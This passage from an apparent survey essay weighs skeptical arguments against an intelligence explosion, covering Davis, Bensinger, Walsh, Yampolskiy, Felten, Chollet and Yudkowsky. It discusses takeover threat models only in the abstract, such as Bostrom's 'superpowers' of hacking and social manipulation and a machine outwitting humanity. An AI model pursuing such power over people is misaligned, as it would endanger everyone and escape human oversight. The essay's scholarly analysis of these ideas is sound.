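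The two stories differ mainly in what the traveller carries. Bensinger's traveller has the finished products of centuries of work, while Davis's has only a mind and its memories. A new AI would start somewhere between the two, with a great deal of knowledge and access to modern computer networks but no equipment of its own. Bensinger claims that it could make up the difference by gathering millennia of experience in a short time, but this conflicts with his concession about particle accelerators.

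Bensinger also disputed Davis's claim that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. According to Bensinger, this assumption is either stronger than anything Bostrom says or trivially true, if "intelligence" simply means the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or particular surroundings. He was content to use the word in that second sense. But that definition moves the doubt about power to an earlier step in the argument, because it is then much less obvious that a machine that gets better at writing AI software is becoming more intelligent.

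*Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's sixth chapter, lists six "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation, technology research and amplifying one's own intelligence. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with all six would be powerful almost by definition, but Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that one of them, such as skill at AI research, could be used to build the rest. Davis's comparisons between animals don't bear on that claim, since no animal redesigns its own brain. Bensinger added that evolution would have had difficulty producing the advantages Bostrom lists, so their absence in nature is weak evidence that engineers couldn't build them.

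A commenter on the guide raises a better question for Bostrom, which is why general intelligence should get the credit for human dominance when the decisive change may have been an improvement in storing and passing on information. Bostrom mentions in his opening that people accumulate knowledge over generations far better than other species do. An improvement in passing on knowledge would explain Davis's observation that brains grew for so long without much effect. This explanation doesn't clearly favour either side, because software can copy and share what it learns more easily than people can.

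Davis also accused Bostrom of believing that a machine could have "virtual omnipotence" and easily outwit eight billion people who object to being enslaved or exterminated. In 2019 he described the idea as "if you're smart enough you get to be God". Bensinger answered that people are far from omnipotent and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. His reply shows that Bostrom's position doesn't require omnipotence, but it leaves open whether an AI would have such an advantage over people, who would be able to anticipate the threat.

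An intelligence explosion could happen even if Davis is entirely right about power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor relied much more on the distinction between intelligence and power in 2025.

### What Davis conceded

Davis proposed instructing a superintelligence to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable people, now dead, would mostly have seriously disapproved of. He admitted that this would be impossible until an AI had very powerful understanding, so he was granting for the sake of argument that such a machine might exist and need restraining.

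He also agreed that general AI is potentially dangerous and that a foolish or malicious person might build one without a moral sense. He didn't object to rules that would stop research "far short of human intelligence", in the spirit of the biologists' Asilomar guidelines, and thought they wouldn't affect any actual research for the foreseeable future.

That confidence came from a separate argument about the state of the field, which Davis made in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2013). He described recent programs that identified the type of bird in a photograph about 40 per cent of the time. He wrote that accuracy on such tasks usually reached a plateau, after which a 3 per cent improvement took months of work. He compared the pursuit of human-level AI to fusion power and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. His only comment on machines that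 make themselves smarter was that he had seen nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that anyone was close to building one.

In 2019 Davis put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. He still thought human-level AI was decades away, and he said he would be impressed by a program that could read a basic story and answer questions about it. Large language models now do this routinely. Davis had told his interviewer that startling progress on understanding would change his timeline, "and that makes the problem harder". His objections to measuring intelligence on a single scale and to the link between intelligence and power did not depend on that timeline.

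## Toby Walsh's six arguments against the singularity, 2016

Davis objected to treating intelligence as a single number. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, was willing to assume that intelligence could be measured on a scale, but argued that a machine's score would still not grow explosively. He gave six arguments for this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). He presented the paper at a workshop on AI and ethics in Phoenix in February 2016, and *AI Magazine* printed a revised version in autumn 2017.

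Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied to all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), which Walsh had encouraged him to write. He noted that he had raised almost the same objections in a 2015 paper on self-improving software, but had leaned towards thinking a singularity would happen.

### What Walsh grants

In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, and said many of his colleagues did too. He denied only that a machine would then redesign itself so successfully that its intelligence grew exponentially and quickly exceeded the human level by orders of magnitude. He thought we might get superhuman machines but still have to "program much of this painfully ourselves". Even without this runaway growth, he expected AI to have a large effect on work and war, and he wanted governments and researchers to start planning for it.

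It is hard to tell how confident Walsh was, because in different places he wrote that there "will not be" runaway growth, that a singularity is "improbable", and that we "might never" see one. Most of his arguments support only the last of these claims, because they describe ways a self-improving machine could fail to produce runaway growth without showing that it must fail.

### The fast-thinking dog

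Electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons, and some proponents of the singularity expect this to make machines more intelligent than people. Walsh replied, adapting an idea from Vernor Vinge, that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He argued that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

Yampolskiy disputed Walsh's "fast thinking dog" argument. He wrote that people have taught animals sign language and some basic arithmetic, and that with thousands of years of training a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess. He answered the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by saying that some people missing most of their brain have near-normal abilities. He added that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

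This is one of Yampolskiy's weakest replies. Nobody has tested what a dog could learn in a thousand years of training, and patients with missing brain tissue still have human brains. The processor example assumes that someone has already written the speech recognition program, but the dog has no such program to run. He also pointed out that IQ tests are timed, so speed would raise a machine's score, but extra speed helps only a test-taker who can answer the questions.

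Walsh's own paper contains a better objection. He attributed the recent success of deep learning largely to bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, which need more processing power, and he quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun saying that earlier networks "were not big enough". In those cases more computing produced more capable systems because engineers used it to train the systems rather than to run a finished program faster. A fast machine can also get through years of recorded or simulated experience much faster than a person.

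Walsh's argument works against the claim that speed alone could raise a machine from a dog's level of intelligence to a person's. But Good's argument starts from a machine that is already a better designer than people, and Walsh expected such machines to exist. Extra speed would be much more useful in such a machine than in a dog.

### Human intelligence as a tipping point

Walsh called his next argument "anthropocentric" because he thought proponents gave human intelligence a special importance that it doesn't have. Bostrom had written in 2002 that human-level AI would lead quickly to something greater. Walsh asked whether "human-level" meant the level of an average person or of the smartest person who ever lived. He argued that human intelligence covers a range on a spectrum that starts with cockroaches and mice, and that Copernicus and Darwin should have taught people not to think of themselves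 as special. He allowed that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point. But placing it at the human level assumes that people are intelligent enough to start the process, which is what proponents are trying to prove.

Yampolskiy replied by citing the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and memory can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, an idealised computer. He concluded that human-level intelligence is special because it is equivalent to a universal machine. But apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers have been universal in this sense for decades, and none has started an intelligence explosion. The thesis is about what a machine could eventually compute, so it doesn't show how good the machine is at finding better designs in a reasonable time.

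In 2015 Yampolskiy's view had been closer to Walsh's. He pointed out that people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. He thought it was unclear how far above the human level a machine would have to be before it understood itself.

A simpler reason to care about the human level is that people currently do the research that improves AI. Once a machine can do that research as well as they can, developers can run many copies of the machine. This would be true even if human intelligence isn't special, though it wouldn't guarantee that progress accelerates.

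Walsh extended the argument in his book *2062: The World That AI Made* (2018). He thought the tipping point was unlikely to be below the human level, because if it were, people could probably simulate such a machine today, use it to build a smarter one and so begin the process. He argued that the tipping point must therefore be at or above the human level, and that it may be so far above that people could never build the machine.

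The step about simulation is doubtful, because in 2018 nobody could simulate the mind of a mouse, although mice are less intelligent than people. Walsh's forecast also weakens his conclusion, because if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines can help people reach a higher tipping point.

### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh considered the "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. He accused proponents of the singularity of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that had not led to better deep learning. People had to improve deep learning themselves, with difficulty. *2062* gives the example of Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. If it had to learn Mandarin again, it would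 take just as long as the first time.

He also drew evidence from human intelligence and learning. IQ scores have risen slowly over the past century, and in *2062* he noted that the usual explanations are better nutrition, healthcare and access to school, not better ways of teaching. In the 2016 paper he also claimed that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities. Walsh (2017) dropped this sentence from the *AI Magazine* version but still wondered whether electronic brains would get beyond "a fraction of their fundamental capabilities". In 2016 he stressed how hard it is for people to learn to learn better, but later, in *2062*, he contrasted Deep Speech 2 with people, who become better learners as they learn new tasks.

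Walsh aimed the argument at a sentence by Chalmers, who had written that if people produce an AI by machine learning, it will probably not be long before "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" and extend the learning process. Chalmers was predicting that human engineers would go on improving a program that already worked, so this step of his argument did not require the machine to improve itself. Walsh could fairly reply that learning algorithms had been slow and hard to improve. But using more data and larger networks also extends the learning process, and by Walsh's own account this had worked very well.

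Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it could improve its successor up to whatever limits exist, if improvement is possible at all. He admitted that this last condition was speculation, and called the meta-intelligence argument "probably the strongest" of the six.

His point about the definition is a good answer to Walsh. If a machine is better than people at AI research, improving AI is one of the tasks it does well, so the two abilities that Walsh wanted to separate are the same. Baidu built Deep Speech 2 to transcribe speech, so it did not improve deep learning. Developers now use AI systems for AI research, including work on learning algorithms.

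A machine can be a better AI researcher than any person and still find each improvement harder than the last. Yampolskiy mentioned Chalmers's assumption that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, but didn't defend it. Walsh is therefore wrong if he means that machines can't do AI research, but he may be right that their doing it won't lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Diminishing returns

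According to Walsh, proponents usually assume that each generation of machines improves on the last by a constant fraction, but most AI systems had improved quickly at first and then become very hard to improve further. He argued that a machine could improve itself forever without ever passing a certain level. If each generation "only improves by half the last change", the system will never more than double its intelligence.

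If each gain is half the previous one, the machine will stay within double its starting level only if the first gain is no more than half that level. Suppose the machine starts at 1 and its first gain is g. The gains g, g/2, g/4, g/8 and so on add up to 2g, so the machine approaches a level of 1 + 2g, which is more than 2 if g is more than one half. If the first gain is 1, the machine approaches 3. If the first gain is 10, it approaches 21 and reaches 19.75 in only four generations.

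A 21-fold increase may not meet Walsh's definition of a singularity, since the growth isn't exponential and 21 is little more than one order of magnitude. But a machine that started at the human level and became 21 times as intelligent, on any reasonable scale, would still be far more intelligent than people. Diminishing returns could therefore prevent endless growth and still allow the outcome that worries people.

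Yampolskiy replied that gains can shrink forever and still add up to infinity. His example was the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which eventually passes any number. He was right that shrinking gains don't imply a ceiling, but this series grows extremely slowly. The table compares the harmonic series with Walsh's series for a machine that starts at 1.

| Generations | Gains halve, first gain 0.5 | Gains halve, first gain 10 | Harmonic gains, first gain 0.5 |
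|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 21.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| No end | 2 | 21 | No limit |

The machine in the last column improves without limit, but it would take about 130 quadrillion generations to overtake the one that levels off at 21, or about four billion years at one generation per second. Whether the gains have a limit therefore matters much less than how large the early gains are and how long each generation takes. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy estimated these.

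Yampolskiy also suggested that a system's discoveries might have more effect as the system improved, and concluded that it was "just as possible" that returns would not diminish. He gave no evidence for this, and showing that both outcomes are possible would not show that they are equally likely.

As evidence, Walsh noted that machine learning programs often stop improving at a particular task. This is partly because of how researchers measure performance. A program that already gets 99 per cent of a test right can gain only one more percentage point, even if the methods behind it are still improving quickly.

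The cost of research is better evidence. Thorstad later argued that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and *Summary* gives his examples of drug and agricultural research, where returns on spending have fallen rapidly. But people did that research, and proponents of an explosion expect machines to also increase the supply of researchers. They can therefore accept that ideas are getting harder to find and still expect progress to speed up.

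Walsh added a second kind of diminishing returns, which he took from a 2011 article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves. They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow progress in understanding cognition. Walsh concluded that even exponential improvement in AI systems might not be enough, because the problems they have to solve could get harder even faster. He noted that some people think this is already happening in theoretical physics.

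In Bostrom's terms, the complexity brake is recalcitrance that rises with intelligence. It prevents an explosion only if recalcitrance rises fast enough to cancel the growing effort that machines put into research, and Walsh did not say how fast he thought it would rise. Allen and Greaves were writing about scientific understanding, but deep learning improved a great deal without a matching advance in the theory of how minds work. The brake matters less if engineers can keep making progress without such a theory. Yampolskiy doesn't mention the brake in his reply.

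### Limits on minds and computers

Walsh's last two arguments concern limits. Physical laws will constrain any thinking machine, since nothing travels faster than light and nobody can predict when a given atom will decay. He conceded that these limits are probably much higher for electronics than for brains. He thought limits might also emerge from complexity, as with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He saw no reason to think human intelligence is close to a limit, but little reason to think any limit must be far above it.

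Dunbar's number is a strange choice because it comes from a correlation between brain size and group size among primates. If that correlation applied to machines, a larger computer would presumably have a higher limit, and engineers can build larger computers.

Yampolskiy reasonably answered that the limits of intelligence may be so far away that machines could undergo what looks like an explosion long before reaching them. He then suggested that physical constants might change over time, perhaps faster than machine intelligence improves. This is speculation, and a constant could just as well change in a way that made computing harder. He also compared the limits to the edge of the universe, which a traveller can never reach because space is expanding. But an expanding universe doesn't make anyone more capable, and it puts distant resources further out of reach.

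Walsh based his final argument on computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. For some problems, the computing required by known methods grows so fast with the size of the problem that even exponentially better hardware can't keep up. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Walsh acknowledged that these results are mostly about the worst case, and that AI programs often succeed by using heuristics, shortcuts that usually work. But heuristics have limits too, and he expected that even a superhuman machine couldn't solve some kinds of problem well.

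Yampolskiy replied that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is enough to answer Walsh's argument, since people face the same mathematical limits and some are still much better at science than others.

Walsh then claimed that quantum computers, or yet-undiscovered "hypercomputers", could avoid most of these limits. This was a mistake, because quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems, and researchers know of no quantum algorithm that efficiently solves the hardest common search problems.

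Complexity theory counts against an intelligence explosion only if designing better AI is itself a problem on which extra computing power brings little improvement. Walsh did not show that it is, but Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, argued this in January 2018.

### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Felten was not a machine learning researcher, but he had studied complexity theory. He wrote four posts on the singularity for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). One was about chess programs. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent of the points in their games. For more than 30 years the ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line, while computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace.

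Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. A machine's skill as a designer would then grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence, so that dI/dt = log(I). After a long time T, its intelligence would be roughly T log(T), which is only slightly faster than linear growth. If T goes from 100 to 1,000, intelligence increases about fifteenfold, rather than tenfold.

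He found it "very plausible" that machine design works like this, but he wasn't sure, and he thought the burden was on proponents of the singularity to show otherwise. The logarithm is the same as in Yudkowsky's fizzle, and Felten's evidence for it comes from one board game.

Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo ratings is exponential growth in quality. Walsh had already pointed out in 2016 that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, because exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on its logarithm. He then set the problem aside and assumed that there was some "appropriate and reasonable" scale.

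In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the mathematics. He defined a second rating, ExpElo, as the exponential of the Elo rating. Both ratings give the same predictions about who will win, but Elo uses the difference between two players' ratings and ExpElo uses their ratio. The best programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year. Under the standard formula, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so the same record could be described as ExpElo growth of 33 per cent a year, doubling every 2.4 years.

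Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it in arguments about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's player classes are 200 points wide. But these reasons only show that Elo is convenient for comparing people. His argument against an explosion depends on choosing Elo, since on the ExpElo scale exponentially more computing has produced exponentially better chess.

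A reader, Sami Liedes, commented that players can only be ranked from worse to better, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true of chess, but said other tasks have a natural measure, such as the percentage of images a program gets wrong. He developed this idea in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. Error rates have a similar problem, however, because a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent can be described as an improvement of one percentage point or as a halving of the number of mistakes.

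The same disagreement has come up over recent measurements of AI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two popular graphs. One, from the research group Epoch AI, shows an index of AI capabilities rising in roughly a straight line. The other, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, shows exponential growth in "time horizons", the length of the tasks that a system can complete about half the time.

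The post calls these graphs "essentially the same" because METR's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a system's total score on METR's tasks. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. Someone who cites only one of these graphs as evidence for or against an explosion has therefore already chosen a scale for measuring capability.

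Walsh distinguished exponential growth, such as 2^t, from growth with a true mathematical singularity, such as 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The logarithm of 2^t is a straight line, but the logarithm of 1/(1 − t) still goes to infinity at t = 1. Switching between Elo and ExpElo can therefore change whether growth is linear or exponential, but not whether it becomes infinite on a particular date.

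Felten thought infinite growth was very unlikely. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that human output had grown faster than exponentially over most of history. World population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. Christiano agreed that this couldn't continue indefinitely, but asked whether there was still room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year. Felten's claim was too strong, though the history of population doesn't show that machine intelligence would follow the same pattern.

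Both of Felten's scales also have a ceiling, which is perfect play. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put a perfect player's rating at about 3,600. Stockfish, then the leading program, was at around 3,400, and AlphaZero, a new program from Google's DeepMind, was at perhaps 3,500. Felten expected progress to level off within a few years. One commenter, a correspondence chess master, thought AlphaZero's new style of play showed that programs were still far from perfect.

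If Regan's estimate is right, the limit in chess is about 700 rating points above the best human players. They would score roughly 2 per cent against perfect play. This supports Walsh's point that a limit need not be unimaginably far away. But chess has fixed rules and a best possible result, and nobody has shown that AI research has a comparable ceiling.

### Walsh's later views

In *2062*, Walsh argued mainly that the singularity is not inevitable. This claim is easier to defend than his 2016 statement that runaway growth will not happen, and many proponents could accept it. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but Chalmers made every step of his argument conditional on nothing getting in the way.

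Walsh also thought it significant that proponents of the singularity were usually futurists or philosophers, not AI researchers. This was an exaggeration even then, because about three in ten of the researchers surveyed in 2016 thought the argument for an explosion was probably correct.

Walsh's forecasts for human-level AI varied. In his book *2062*, he said it would take at least half a century and perhaps more than a century, which would mean 2068 at the earliest. He explained in Firstpost's *Toby Walsh on the difference between human and artificial intelligence* that the year in the title came from a survey of 300 colleagues.

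By 2025, Walsh was writing less about whether an intelligence explosion would happen and more about what superintelligent machines would do. In *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, Walsh (2025) wrote that it would be "conceited" to think computers would match human intelligence but not surpass it. He described Good's intelligence explosion but did not repeat any of his own six arguments against it. He was surprised by the speed of progress and the money involved, which he put at nearly a billion US dollars a day.

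Another reason Walsh gave for not being greatly worried is that intelligence brings wisdom and humility. He also argued that humanity already has a kind of superintelligence, because people collectively know things that no individual does, such as how to build a nuclear power station, and that competition between companies keeps this collective intelligence in check.

None of this bears on how fast machine intelligence could grow. The argument about competition assumes that no system gets far ahead of the others, but some proponents expect an explosion to put one system far ahead. The claim about wisdom is hard to reconcile with Walsh's remark in the same essay that intelligent people attach too much importance to intelligence.

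Walsh's tone was more urgent in a February 2026 speech at Australia's National Press Club. UNSW Sydney's *Dangerously unprepared* (2026) reports that he called AI both an extraordinary opportunity and a serious threat, and demanded urgent regulation.

Walsh wrote in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* in September 2026 that superintelligence was "still perhaps some distance away", because current systems are very good at particular problems but not more intelligent than people in every domain. He acknowledged that readers might be less optimistic because AI had recently solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He also argued that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily have the power to achieve its goals, since a machine trying to cover the planet with paperclip factories would still need planning permission.

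According to Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, Walsh now thinks AI is most likely to do harm without an intelligence explosion, by speeding up a breakdown of society through job losses, misinformation, political polarisation and the replacement of human relationships with artificial ones.

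## François Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on its environment, 2017

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras and worked at Google, denied that general intelligence exists, whereas Walsh was willing to assume that machine intelligence can be measured on a sensible scale. Chollet argued that a mind's abilities come from its body, upbringing and culture as well as its brain, so a machine could not become vastly more intelligent just by redesigning its own brain.

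Chollet published the argument in November 2017 in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which he now lists on his website as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". His one-line summary there attributes the idea of an intelligence explosion to "a profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of systems that improve themselves. The first half of the essay is about intelligence, and the second half argues that self-improving systems progress only linearly.

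Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in December 2017, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He reasoned that a bad argument is still bad even if its conclusion is true, so he set out to check whether Chollet's arguments were valid rather than to make the whole case for an explosion.

### Which step carries the conclusion

The first half of the essay has five steps:

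1. No problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, so there is no general intelligence, only intelligence at particular problems.
2. Every intelligent system we know is specialised. A Go program is good at Go, an octopus at being an octopus and a human at being human.
3. A mind also needs a suitable body, upbringing and culture. Improving only the brain is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more.
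4. People with exceptionally high IQs don't have proportionally exceptional achievements.
5. No single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. Civilisation may eventually do so, but a superhuman AI will be no more able to do it alone than a person is.

The conclusion depends on step 5, the only step that contradicts Good's claim that a machine more capable than people could design a better one. Someone could accept the other four and still expect an explosion, because AI research is itself a particular problem, and Good's argument requires only a machine that specialises in it and has learned from human culture. Chalmers had already said that a narrow ability such as programming would be enough. The earlier steps matter if they give reason to think that what is true of a single human brain is true of any single mind.

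### The no-free-lunch theorem

Step 1 relies on a result about averages over every possible function from a fixed set of inputs to a fixed set of outputs, with each function weighted equally. Learning methods that see some of a function's values and predict the others all get the same share of predictions right on average. Methods that search for the input with the best output also perform equally well on average, provided they never check an input twice.

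An example with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, 0 and 1, shows why. There are four possible functions from inputs to outputs. A learner sees the output for A and has to guess the output for B. In the table, one learner always guesses that the two outputs match, and another always guesses that they differ.

| Function | Output for A | Output for B | Guess "same" | Guess "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
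| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right for two functions out of four, and so is one that always guesses 0. No cleverer rule would help, because whatever the output for A is, two functions still fit it, and they give different outputs for B. Searching gives the same result. A search for an output of 1 succeeds immediately for functions 3 and 4 if it checks A first, and for functions 2 and 4 if it checks B first.

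The theorem's result depends entirely on giving every function equal weight. If the outputs match nine times out of ten in some world, the first learner is right 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to that world, because some functions turn up there more often than others.

Yudkowsky made the same point about a coin. Someone who starts out believing that every sequence of flips is equally likely can never learn anything from experience. There are 32 sequences of five flips, and two of them begin with four heads. One ends in heads and the other in tails, so after four heads the probability of tails is still one half. It would still be one half after a thousand heads.

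Laplace's rule of succession starts from the assumption that the coin has some fixed bias, and that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, this gives 5/6 for heads and 1/6 for tails. To see where the 1/6 comes from, let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads. The probability of four heads is θ⁴, which averages 1/5 over all values of θ, and the probability of five heads is θ⁵, which averages 1/6. Four heads followed by tails therefore has probability 1/5 − 1/6 = 1/30, which is one sixth of 1/5.

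Laplace's rule contains no information about any particular coin, yet it works for a coin with any bias and loses little accuracy if the coin is fair. But if heads and tails alternate perfectly, it keeps giving heads a probability of about one half, while a person soon notices the pattern. Yudkowsky ranked predictors by how many kinds of regularity they can learn. A rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 0.73 is at the bottom, followed by Laplace's rule and then a person. At the top is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable pattern and favours the simple ones, but which no real computer can run. So one mind can be more general than another in a world with regularities, even though no mind is general across all mathematically possible worlds.

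The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial, and Yudkowsky quotes him as saying that using it "to claim anything useful about the limits of AI, is not a promising sign." If the theorem ruled out machines that are much better than humans at the problems humans care about, it would also rule out humans who are much better than chimpanzees at those problems.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) accepted that the no free lunch theorem is unrealistic in assuming a uniform distribution over problems, because the tasks that matter in our universe don't fit it. He still used the theorem, but only to show that a learner has to make assumptions about its data. He thought people learn so well because they are born with good assumptions.

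He still held that human intelligence is specialised, but now he argued this from evidence. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a plane, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. They are also bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers and struggle badly with navigation puzzles in four dimensions. These limits give no reason to doubt superintelligence, since a machine without them would be more capable than a person.

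### Bodies, upbringing and IQ

Chollet's example for step 3 was a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He asked whether it would learn to use its eight legs, or survive more than a few days. A human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that moves, and he argued that it needs these expectations to take control of its body.

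Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows whether the part of the brain that controls movement is this rigid. It might work like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which gives a starting estimate of 73 per cent for heads. If the true chance of heads is 7 per cent, the estimate falls to 13 per cent after a thousand more flips and to below 8 per cent after ten thousand. Such a built-in expectation slows learning but does not prevent it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and expected they could learn to control an octopus-shaped robot from a console.

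The example is also persuasive because it puts the brain alone in the sea. A mind that can use tools has other ways to deal with an unfamiliar body or place. People have walked on the Moon, where no human could survive unaided, because the laws of physics they had learned on Earth still held there.

His evidence about upbringing was stronger. According to Chollet, children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language after they return to society, though he admitted that there are few such cases. Yudkowsky compared this with how sight develops. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light, because evolution never had to produce one that could. Nearly all children grow up around other people, so evolution could rely on that too. An engineer building an AI wouldn't necessarily face the same requirement, just as people can build cars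 even though natural selection never produced an animal with wheels.

This answers the claim that a mind must have a childhood like ours, but Chollet still has a good point about where human abilities come from. Large language models provide evidence for both sides. They learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they depend on human culture, as Chollet's argument would suggest. But developers can train a model on that text in a few months, without raising it in a family, and then copy it as often as they like. Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience, but he denied that anyone had shown the amount to be large, or that gathering it must take three decades rather than three days.

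Step 4 of Chollet's argument is about people who already have a human body and upbringing. He granted that someone with an IQ of 130 is much more likely to do well in life than someone with an IQ of 70, but said the correlation breaks down at higher scores. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, he noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. He estimated that about 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and asked how many would ever solve a problem a tenth as important as Watson's.

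Feynman and Watson are weaker evidence than they seem, because so few people have IQs of 170 or higher. IQ tests are designed so that between 8 and 9 per cent of people score in the 120s or 130s, which in 2017 meant more than 600 million people. They outnumbered Chollet's 50,000 people with IQs of 170 or higher by at least 12,000 to one. Even if each person in the smaller group were a thousand times more likely to make a great discovery, about twelve great discoverers would still come from the larger group for each one from the smaller. Discoverers like Feynman and Watson would therefore be likely to come from the larger group whether or not very high intelligence helps.

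Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky returned to his point that Einstein's brain differed very little from other people's, and supported it with genetics. He argued that Einstein could not have had a complex mental mechanism that other people lack. If such a mechanism needed ten genetic parts and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, too few for natural selection to have built it up. So differences between people are differences among very similar machines, and they can't set a limit for machines of another kind. Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't also let us conclude that no human could reach the Moon, since even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

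The chimpanzee example shows that we can't infer a limit on all minds from the best member of one species. It is weaker evidence of what a better brain can achieve. As Chollet argued, people ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today and didn't build rockets either. But culture isn't enough, since chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't become scientists. Chollet's other example, a smart human raised in the jungle, has the same weakness as Davis's genius in a Neolithic village, because a new AI would start with much of what people already know.

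### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, had started from a large store of human games of Go. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the world's best players.

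If Yudkowsky is right, three of Chollet's generalisations fail for Go. The program reached mastery without human culture, it wasn't limited by the best human performance, and a single system surpassed what a civilisation had learned over many generations. Yudkowsky asked why a future machine shouldn't do the same for scientific reasoning. He argued that if Chollet thought building AI was a special case, Chollet had to say what made it special and why anyone should believe it.

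AlphaGo Zero could generate as much experience as it needed by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate the exact rules of Go with very little computation and every game ends with a clear winner to learn from. Scientists can't do the same, because they are still trying to find the rules of what they study. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug works has to wait for cells or patients to respond, and self-play produces no new facts about either.

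Chollet developed this answer in 2019. He argued that unlimited training data lets engineers reach any level of skill without making a system better at handling something new. He wrote that a program could play a video game well just by storing a dense sample of situations with a good response to each, then looking up the nearest one. His example was OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. It beat top professionals, but when OpenAI opened it to the public, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet also knew of no use for AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero outside board games.

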